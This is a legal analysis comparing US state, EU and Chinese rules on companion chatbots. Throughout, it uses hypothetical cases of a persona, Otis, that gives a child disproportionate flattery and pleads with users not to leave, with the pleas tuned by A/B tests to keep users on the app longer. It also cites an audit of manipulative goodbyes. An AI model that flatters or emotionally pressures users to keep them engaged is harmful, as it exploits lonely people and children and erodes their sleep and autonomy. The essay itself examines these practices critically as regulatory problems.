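### Adam's Law

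California followed SB 243 in 2026 with SB 1119, named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The new law forbids much more, but it doesn't restore the clause on unpredictable rewards.

The bill's treatment of flattery changed late. The version that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed in July 2026 required operators to prevent "excessively sycophantic" replies, meaning those whose flattery was likely to have the substantial effect of impairing the user's autonomy, decision-making or choice. The final text, which GovBuddy reproduces, omits both the phrase and the test, and instead requires operators to take reasonable measures to prevent "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context".

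This makes the rule much easier to apply. Under the July draft, Nadia's lawyers would have needed evidence of how flattery affects people's judgement, such as the experiments by Cheng and colleagues. Now they can compare Otis's praise with her homework. Calling her the most gifted writer he has ever met is out of proportion to one page about volcanoes, while "your opening is clear" is not. The lawyers don't have to show that anyone designed the praise or that it changed anything she did.

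The new rule is also further from a test of manipulation, because it applies whether or not the chatbot interfered with anyone's choices. It would cover a chatbot that gushes over every drawing a child makes, even if the child dismisses the praise and closes the app. A legislature may reasonably want to prevent such flattery for its own sake.

The law still defines a dark pattern in terms of impaired choice. But the law bans dark patterns only in the design of the controls and safety features it requires. For example, Nightjar could not hide the switch for a time limit, but the ban would not cover its badge.

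Otis's plea could break two of the law's rules. The first bars discouraging a child from taking breaks or suggesting that she needs to return frequently. Unlike Washington's rule, it applies even if the chatbot wasn't designed to do this. The second bars claims that a chatbot is "sentient, conscious, capable of emotion, or human", such as "I get so lonely without you". An appeal to curiosity, such as "one more thing", would break only the first rule.

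#### Time limits, memory and notifications

The time limits in the July draft remain as default settings. A child may spend up to an hour in one continuous session and two hours a day in total on an operator's companion chatbots, and only a parent can change these limits. If Nadia has no linked parent account, the limits stay on. They would rarely stop someone who opens the app often but briefly.

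The defaults also switch off notifications and the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations. For 16- and 17-year-olds, the law lets a chatbot store old conversations that the user can choose to continue, as long as the operator does not use them to build a lasting profile. The memory rule may matter more than the ban on flattery, because a companion that remembers nothing about Nadia has much less information to tailor its praise or pleas to her.

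The badge and the selfies remain under this law. It requires operators to assess foreseeable risks to children and take reasonable measures against them, much as the EU's Digital Services Act does for large platforms. But psychological harm counts only if it is severe, and Nightjar could conclude that a badge doesn't cause severe harm. *A Victory for Children*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla, calls the law the most comprehensive protection in the United States for children who use chatbots. That may be true overall, but Oregon's law covers rewards better.

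### Knowing that the user is a child

Suppose Nadia told Nightjar that she was 19. Whether the laws protect her then depends on what the company knew or should have known.

Washington's rules apply if the operator knows that a user is a minor or if the chatbot is "directed to minors". Gluck points out that the law neither defines that phrase nor authorises an agency to explain it. An app with cartoon characters and school storylines might qualify, but Nightjar, which also has users like Ruth, probably would not. The company would also have little reason to ask more about Nadia's age, since the answer could only add to its duties.

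Oregon's test requires only that the operator "has reason to believe" a user is a minor. Nadia's homework and her complaints about her ninth-grade teacher would be good evidence. Nightjar could not easily claim to have overlooked these details if its model had used them to personalise her chats.

Adam's Law requires the operator to determine a user's age, regardless of what it already knows. The operator must first use the age bracket supplied by the phone's operating system or app store. If that fails, it must rely on the age determination required by California's law on addictive feeds. Alternatively, it can apply the protections for children to everyone. Ruth would then get them too, and she could change the time limits only once the operator actually knew that she was an adult.

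Adam's Law repeals the duties in SB 243 that apply only to known minors, including the reminder to take a break. It sets no date for this, so the repeal should take effect in January 2027 with most of California's other new laws. The replacement protections begin on 1 July 2027. Nadia would apparently have fewer protections during those six months than she has now, which may be a drafting mistake.

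### Reasonable measures and remedies

None of the four wordings makes an operator automatically liable for every forbidden message. Each requires reasonable steps or measures, since no company can guarantee what a model will write. Nadia would therefore need more than a screenshot of Otis's plea to prove her case.

Repeated tests of the app would be much better evidence. In the Harvard audit, PolyBuzz gave manipulative replies to most of the test goodbyes, and a company with a rate like that could hardly claim to have taken reasonable measures. A rate of 1% would be easier to defend, although a teenager who said goodnight every day for a year would still have a 97% chance of getting at least one manipulative reply. A regulator could publish a standard set of test goodbyes and a rate above which it will investigate.

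| | SB 243 as enacted | Oregon | Washington | Adam's Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can sue | An injured person | An injured person | The state or an injured consumer | Public prosecutors, a harmed child or her parent |
| What a successful private plaintiff gets | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | The same | Whatever the state's consumer law allows | Actual damages |
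| Start of the rules for minors | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | July 2027 |

Oregon's $1,000 per violation matters because Nadia may be unable to put a dollar value on a month of late nights. But she must still show a loss or some other injury, and the law does not define a violation. Depending on how courts read it, Nightjar could owe $200,000 for 200 pleas if each one counts, or $1,000 if the violation is the company's single failure to take reasonable measures.

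Washington treats any breach as an unfair or deceptive act under its consumer protection law, so Nadia would not have to prove separately that pleading with a child is unfair. But private suits under that law require an injury to business or property. If she lost sleep but no money, she would probably have to leave the case to the attorney general.

Adam's Law is stricter with private plaintiffs than SB 243 is. A child must have suffered actual harm. Financial harm must exceed $1,000, and emotional harm must amount to serious distress. Nadia's ordinary late nights would probably not qualify.

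Public prosecutors do not have to meet those thresholds. They can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. If Nightjar negligently let Otis plead with 10,000 children, it could owe $50 million. Prosecutors are therefore likely to matter more than private plaintiffs in engagement cases, where many children each suffer a small loss.

### Objections from companies and child-safety groups

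The trade groups that opposed SB 243, led by TechNet, said its definition of a companion chatbot was too broad because it included general-purpose models. They asked whether a chatbot that conducts a mock job interview was meeting a user's "social needs". The Assembly committee replied that people also become attached to general chatbots such as ChatGPT. That is true, and a company could easily avoid a definition based on how it markets its product.

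Oregon's definition is narrower, covering only chatbots that remember earlier sessions, ask unprompted questions about emotional topics and keep up a personal dialogue. An operator could try to escape the law by stopping the unprompted questions, though this would partly serve the law's purpose by making the chatbot push a little less for emotional engagement.

The vagueness of some standards gives companies a stronger objection. Aodhan Downey of CCIA, another trade group, told Lima-Strong that AB 1064 contained "subjective" standards that could lead to a wave of lawsuits. His example was a restriction on putting validation of a user's beliefs ahead of accuracy. "Excessive praise" in Washington's law and Adam's Law has the same problem, because judges may disagree about whether a chatbot is encouraging or flattering a user. The requirement of reasonable measures reduces the problem, since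 a company that tests its model for flattery and corrects what it finds should have a good defence.

Child-safety groups complained that lawmakers had conceded too much to the companies. Common Sense Media, the Tech Oversight Project and the California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics withdrew their support for SB 243 shortly before the final votes. The pediatricians warned that the bill could become "an empty gesture rather than meaningful policy". The Tech Oversight Project objected to the loss of independent audits and to new exemptions for video games and smart speakers.

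The pediatricians had praised the clause on rewards in April, but the September objections that Lima-Strong quotes focus on audits and exemptions. The groups did not get the stricter bill either, because Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 1064. Common Sense Media then joined OpenAI in proposing a ballot measure, which they abandoned after other advocates said the legislature should handle the matter. SB 1119 built on that proposal's framework.

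SB 1119 was also weakened somewhat before it became law. CalMatters reports that one draft would have required operators to ensure that their chatbots posed no unreasonable risk of harm to minors, and would have let children claim punitive damages. Neither provision is in the law. The July draft also required annual audits, but the final law requires the first audit by January 2029 and then one every two years.

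Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from audits until 2032. The exemption addresses a complaint from the American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups, that the bill would burden small firms disproportionately. But a small company's companion app can plead with a child as effectively as a large company's, and Nightjar would probably face no audit for years.

Lawmakers strengthened SB 1119's important prohibition on flattery by removing the hardest thing to prove, but they weakened the audits and remedies that support it.

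### The other state laws of 2026

Twelve states had enacted companion chatbot laws by mid-2026, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026), and Arizona's governor had vetoed a bill for one. Adam's Law followed in September.

Some of these states leave enforcement entirely to officials. In Idaho, only the attorney general can sue, starting in July 2027. PolicyRisk's *Idaho S 1297* (2026) reports that an operator pays $1,000 per violation, up to a total of $500,000 unless the actual damages are greater. An operator therefore reaches the cap after 500 violations, and further violations may add no penalty. The Iowa Legislature's *Senate File 2417* (2026), which applies from the same date, also rules out private lawsuits.

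A national company must now decide whether to build a different chatbot for each state and age group. Gluck suggests that some may show every user the hourly notice that Washington requires for minors. Companies could also remove pleas to stay for everyone, because maintaining one persona that accepts a goodbye is simpler than maintaining a second that pleads with adults in certain states. But if the pleas keep adults on the app and the company earns money from their time, it has a reason to maintain both.

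## The EU's ban on manipulative AI and China's rules on human-like chatbots

The American state laws mostly protect minors, so they do little for Ruth, but the European Union and China have rules on manipulative AI that also cover adults. The EU's AI Act bans manipulation only when it distorts someone's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. China's measures regulate the chatbot's conduct more directly, including what it does when a user wants to leave.

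### The two bans in Article 5

Article 5 of the AI Act lists practices that are illegal throughout the EU. The first two concern manipulation.

| Element | Article 5(1)(a) | Article 5(1)(b) |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI system does | Uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones | Exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
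| Objective or effect | Either is enough | Either is enough |
| Change in behaviour | A material distortion that comes from appreciably impairing the ability to make an informed decision, and leads to a decision the person would not otherwise have taken | A material distortion |
| Harm | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely | The same |

A subliminal technique works below conscious awareness, like an image that flashes by too fast to notice. The other techniques in (a) can be visible, since a recital to the Act includes techniques that people are aware of but cannot control or resist. The Act is therefore closer to Klenk in the old dispute about whether manipulation must be hidden, and Otis's plea could qualify even though Ruth can read every word of it.

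The word "purposefully" fits awkwardly with "objective or effect". Nightjar could argue that the technique wasn't purposeful, whatever its effect, because nobody meant Otis to plead. The European Commission largely rejects that defence in its guidelines of February 2025, which are not binding but explain how it interprets the bans. It says a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because they earn it better ratings from people, and it doesn't require the provider to have intended this. A company that took proper precautions against an incidental effect is in a better position.

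Only (a) requires an impaired ability to make an informed decision, so the choice of farewell matters. If Otis falsely says he has something to tell Ruth, she decides to stay because of a false promise, which fits (a) well. "You're leaving already?" gives her no false information, so an authority would have to argue that the pressure itself impaired her decision. Oregon's law, by contrast, bans appeals to guilt or sympathy but probably allows the false promise.

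Under (b), an authority could skip that step, but it would first need to identify a vulnerability that (b) covers. Ruth's most obvious vulnerability is loneliness. Poverty can count as "a specific social or economic situation", but the guidelines exclude loneliness because anyone can experience it. Exploiting loneliness may still fall under (a). The exclusion is questionable for companion apps, because loneliness is probably the weakness that a companion persona is best placed to exploit.

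### Persuasion, companions and unpredictable rewards

The guidelines describe lawful persuasion as open about its aims and respectful of the person's autonomy. It can appeal to emotion as well as reason, but it gives accurate information and leaves people free to decide. A persona that says "I enjoyed tonight, sleep well" would fit this description. Nightjar's A/B tests would count against it, because a company that chooses a farewell based on how many minutes it adds is not concerned with whether the user decides freely.

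Under the guidelines, providers may make an AI companion human-like and emotionally responsive to engage users, as long as they do not also use manipulative or deceptive techniques that are likely to do serious harm. The guidelines express much more concern about children, warning that systems that imitate human feeling can foster unhealthy attachment and distort a child's idea of a real relationship.

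One of their examples of a banned practice comes close to the gifts in Nightjar: a game that uses AI to study each child's behaviour and hands out personalised, unpredictable rewards to encourage compulsive play. The example does not depend on a list of prizes or published odds, so it could cover a reward that a model generates on the spot. Nadia, at 15, would have a fairly good argument that the surprise selfies exploit her age. But the example falls under (b). Ruth, who gets her drawings on the same kind of schedule, would have to rely on (a) and prove more.

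### Slow harm

The best-known worry about the ban is that it will miss companion chatbots because no single conversation does much damage. In *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, Roeingh (2026) writes that lawmakers did not design Article 5 with relationships between people and chatbots in mind. He imagines a companion that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, says it missed her, and promises always to be there. Each message looks harmless, but after months of them the child may rely on the companion instead of on people.

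The AI Act's recital on manipulation includes harms that accumulate over time. Under the guidelines, authorities should consider these cumulative effects, how severe, lasting and reversible the harm is, and how vulnerable the affected people are. Authorities can also act before harm occurs if it is "reasonably likely".

I think that would be a good answer if the difficulty were the wording.

The harder problem is proving a violation, because Article 5(1)(a) requires a decision that the person would not otherwise have made. Dependence develops through hundreds of small decisions, and an authority would have to connect them to one technique.

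The authority's estimate of the harm also depends heavily on which evidence it uses. In the experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, the most effective farewell kept people for an extra 82 seconds. One such farewell every night would take about eight hours a year from a user, which hardly sounds significant. Ruth stayed 40 minutes after saying she was going to bed. If she did that every night, she would lose 243 hours a year, most of them hours of sleep. But nobody knows how much of the 40 minutes the plea caused. So although the ban's wording covers slow harm, authorities probably won't apply it to such harm until somebody runs a trial that lasts for months.

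The Commission's KIDS Act, proposed on 17 September 2026, would require companions and general chatbots open to minors to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". An authority would still have to predict dependence, but would not have to prove a distorted decision or significant harm. Roeingh doubts that providers can tell where attachment becomes dependence, and notes that the proposed article does not expressly address model training, the source of much of chatbots' agreeable behaviour.

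### The average consumer

EU consumer law can also cover manipulative design, and it does not require significant harm. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 bans practices that fall short of professional diligence and are likely to materially distort the average consumer's economic behaviour. It also bans aggressive practices, including "undue influence", which means using a position of power over a consumer to apply pressure that significantly limits their ability to make an informed decision.

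In EU law, the average consumer is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. This is a legal standard, so a court does not rely only on statistics about what most people do. Nightjar would argue that such a person knows Otis is software and can close the app. The EU's Court of Justice weakened that argument somewhat in the 2024 Compass Banca case by accepting that cognitive biases can impair an average consumer's decisions.

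A court can use a lower standard if a practice is likely to affect only a clearly identifiable group that is especially vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity, and the trader could have foreseen this. Loneliness is again not on the list. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) argues in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that vulnerability online depends on the situation, since exhaustion, distress or loneliness can change how anyone responds to pressure. This describes Ruth at 9:30 p.m. better than a fixed list of vulnerable groups does.

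The word "economic" raises another difficulty, because Ruth pays nothing extra when she stays. Under the Commission's 2021 guidance on the directive, continuing to use a service can count as a commercial decision. But the guidance does not bind courts, and the Commission now wants to settle this point, among others, by law.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026, but it is not yet law. It would replace the directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state, and add rules on dark patterns and addictive design (European Commission, *Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) point out in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that this proposal and the KIDS Act are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

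Three changes would help someone in Ruth's position. First, the text states that continuing to use a service is a "transactional decision" (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*). A plea that changes only how long she stays could then count even if she buys nothing.

The second is a general ban on interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate. The wording resembles Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, but EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that the ban would bind every trader with an online interface, not only platforms. It would therefore cover Nightjar, which falls outside Article 25 because it does not publish its users' posts.

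An annex lists ten dark patterns that would be unfair in all circumstances. One is repeatedly pressing people to reverse a decision. This might cover Otis pleading again after Ruth's second goodbye, though the drafters presumably had pop-ups in mind. Another is a fake notification that someone has contacted the user. Whether "Otis sent you a message" is fake depends on whether Otis counts as someone, which courts may have to decide.

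The third change is Article 17, on addictive features. Domínguez de Olazábal says these include autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, streaks and "certain AI interactions". 东方财富网's *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026), a Chinese report on the leaked draft, describes the last group as AI systems that simulate a personal relationship to encourage continued interaction. Companies would have to let adults switch such features off. Stanciuc's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) says the duty applies whether the designers intended compulsive use or it was reasonably foreseeable.

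A switch works well for a streak, which Ruth could turn off without losing anything else. It works less well for a simulated relationship, because turning that off might replace Otis with a chatbot that only answers questions politely. Nightjar could offer a narrower switch that stops only the pleas, but it is unclear whether the proposal would require one that specific.

#### An off switch or a safer default

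The Commission considered turning these features off by default for everyone but rejected the idea, partly because it would disrupt business models and consumers' experience. Domínguez de Olazábal finds this hard to accept and expects confusing settings that people come to resent, as happened with cookie banners. She cites the Commission's own consultation, in which 58% of the respondents who supported EU action on addictive design preferred that users opt in. That figure excludes everyone who opposed action, so it is weaker evidence than it looks.

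There is fairly encouraging evidence that people use such switches. Most participants in Allcott and colleagues' study set limits when offered them, though the surveys nudged them to do so. The people who most need a switch may still be the least likely to look for it at bedtime, but a default setting would reach them.

ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, objects to the whole category. It says that the Commission has no clinical evidence that these features cause addiction, and that a definition based on "compulsive" or "excessive" use could apply to books and television. ITIF is right about the lack of clinical evidence, but a person can overuse an app by their own standards without having a disorder. An off switch also lets people who are happy with the feature keep it, so ITIF's objection is weaker here than it would be against a ban.

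Others wanted bans, and the candidates raised in the consultation included AI companions funded by advertising, according to the EPC's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*. Such a ban would target the incentive for a chatbot to plead with Ruth to stay, since a company that sells advertising earns more for every minute she does. A flat subscription would remove some of that incentive, though the company would still want her to renew.

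The proposal also rewrites the test for vulnerable consumers to include a misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that personal circumstances can make someone vulnerable. A recent bereavement would probably meet that standard, but ordinary loneliness might not, so Ruth could again fall outside the definition.

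The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover in large cross-border cases. Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the text, and Germany has questioned whether the directive needs replacing. The rules would apply 12 months after they enter into force, which is unlikely to be before 2028.

### China's measures

China already has rules for companion chatbots. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published a draft in December 2025 and, with four other agencies, issued the final Interim Measures on human-like interactive AI services in April 2026. The measures took effect on 15 July. They cover services offered to the public in China that imitate a human personality and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. They would not normally cover a customer service bot.

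The measures use several kinds of rule at once:

- **Manipulation.** A provider may not use emotional manipulation to lead users into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests.
- **Dependence.** It may not pander to users excessively or induce emotional dependence or addiction in ways that damage their real relationships.
- **Reminders.** It must make clear that the user is talking to an AI, and remind anyone who has used the service for two hours without a break how long they have been there.
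- **Leaving.** It must provide an easy way out, stop when the user asks to leave, and not obstruct the exit.

Minors get further protection, including a ban on virtual partners and virtual relatives.

The first two rules have the same weakness as their European counterparts, because somebody has to decide what is unreasonable or excessive. The last two are far easier to check. The reminder would not help Ruth, because her evening with Nightjar lasted only an hour and a half. The duty to let users leave is the best of the four provisions, because it applies when a user has said what she wants and requires no theory of manipulation.

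These measures are also part of a system of political control. The same text bars content that the state considers a threat to national security or social order. The December draft had also required providers to assess users' emotions and degree of dependence, which would mean closely monitoring very private conversations. A country could copy the rule on leaving without copying the content bans or the emotional assessments.

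#### Comfort for lonely people

Critics of rules on dependence fear that lonely people will lose something that helps them. Discussing the KIDS Act, Roeingh notes that emotional engagement may be exactly what makes an AI companion useful to a lonely teenager. Short experiments provide evidence for this worry, since talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a stranger.

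The objection is a serious one against a broad ban on fostering dependence, because a cautious company could comply by making its persona colder with everyone, including people who have few other sources of comfort and don't want to use it less. It barely applies to the duty to let people leave, since Otis can be as warm as Ruth likes until 9:30 and then say goodnight.

### Ruth's case under each law

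Suppose Nightjar operates in both the EU and China, and Ruth complains about the plea. The table shows what each rule would require and where her complaint would most likely fail.

| Rule | What someone would have to show | Hardest part |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | A manipulative or deceptive technique impaired Ruth's decision and was reasonably likely to cause significant harm | The harm |
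| AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | The app exploited her age, disability or social or economic situation, with the same harm | Finding a vulnerability that counts |
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | The plea was likely to change an average consumer's commercial decision | That an average consumer would give in, and that staying is a commercial decision |
| Digital Fairness Act, Article 17, as proposed | Nightjar offered no way to switch off a feature that foreseeably encourages compulsive use | That the plea is such a feature |
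| China's duty to let users leave | Ruth asked to leave and the service obstructed her | That "I'm going to bed" was a request to end the service |

Under the Chinese rule, the chat log might be enough evidence. Nightjar would reply that Ruth could have closed the app at any time and that people often mention bed without meaning to go at once. The regulator could then test the app with unmistakable goodbyes, as the Harvard audit did. If Otis pleaded after most of them, Nightjar would have little defense left, and the regulator would not need to prove why Ruth stayed.

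The AI Act requires much more proof. Records of A/B tests would show that Nightjar chose the plea to prolong use. To show that the plea changed users' decisions, the company could run the trial in which it asks users at noon about that night's goodbye. To test for harm, it could give a random half of new users a persona that never pleads, then compare the two groups' sleep, time with friends and failed attempts to cut down after six months. An authority cannot easily run either trial itself, and a company that expects bad results has a strong incentive not to run them.

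That burden is partly justified, because Article 5 carries the Act's heaviest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A penalty of that size should require more than an annoying message. But adults in the EU have no lighter rule aimed at the plea. The proposed off switch would provide one only if the final text clearly covers such pleas.

### Enforcement so far

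The bans in Article 5 have applied since 2 February 2025, and national authorities have been able to fine violators since August 2025. There appears to be no public decision against a companion chatbot under either ban. Italy's fine against Replika, the main European penalty in this field, was based on data protection law.

Consumer authorities have started to look at engagement design in games. In January 2026 Italy's competition authority opened investigations into Activision Blizzard over Diablo Immortal and Call of Duty: Mobile, partly because their designs allegedly pushed players into long sessions and purchases. If the authority found that pushing players into long sessions was itself an aggressive practice, the finding would be useful to someone like Ruth even before the Digital Fairness Act becomes law.

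China's known cases against companion apps came before its new measures and were about sexual content. Shanghai's internet regulator summoned the operator of the role-play app Zhumengdao in June 2025 over content harmful to minors. Later that year, a Shanghai court sentenced two people behind another app, Alien Chat, to prison for obscene material, and they appealed. No published penalty under the new measures seems to concern a chatbot that kept users from leaving.
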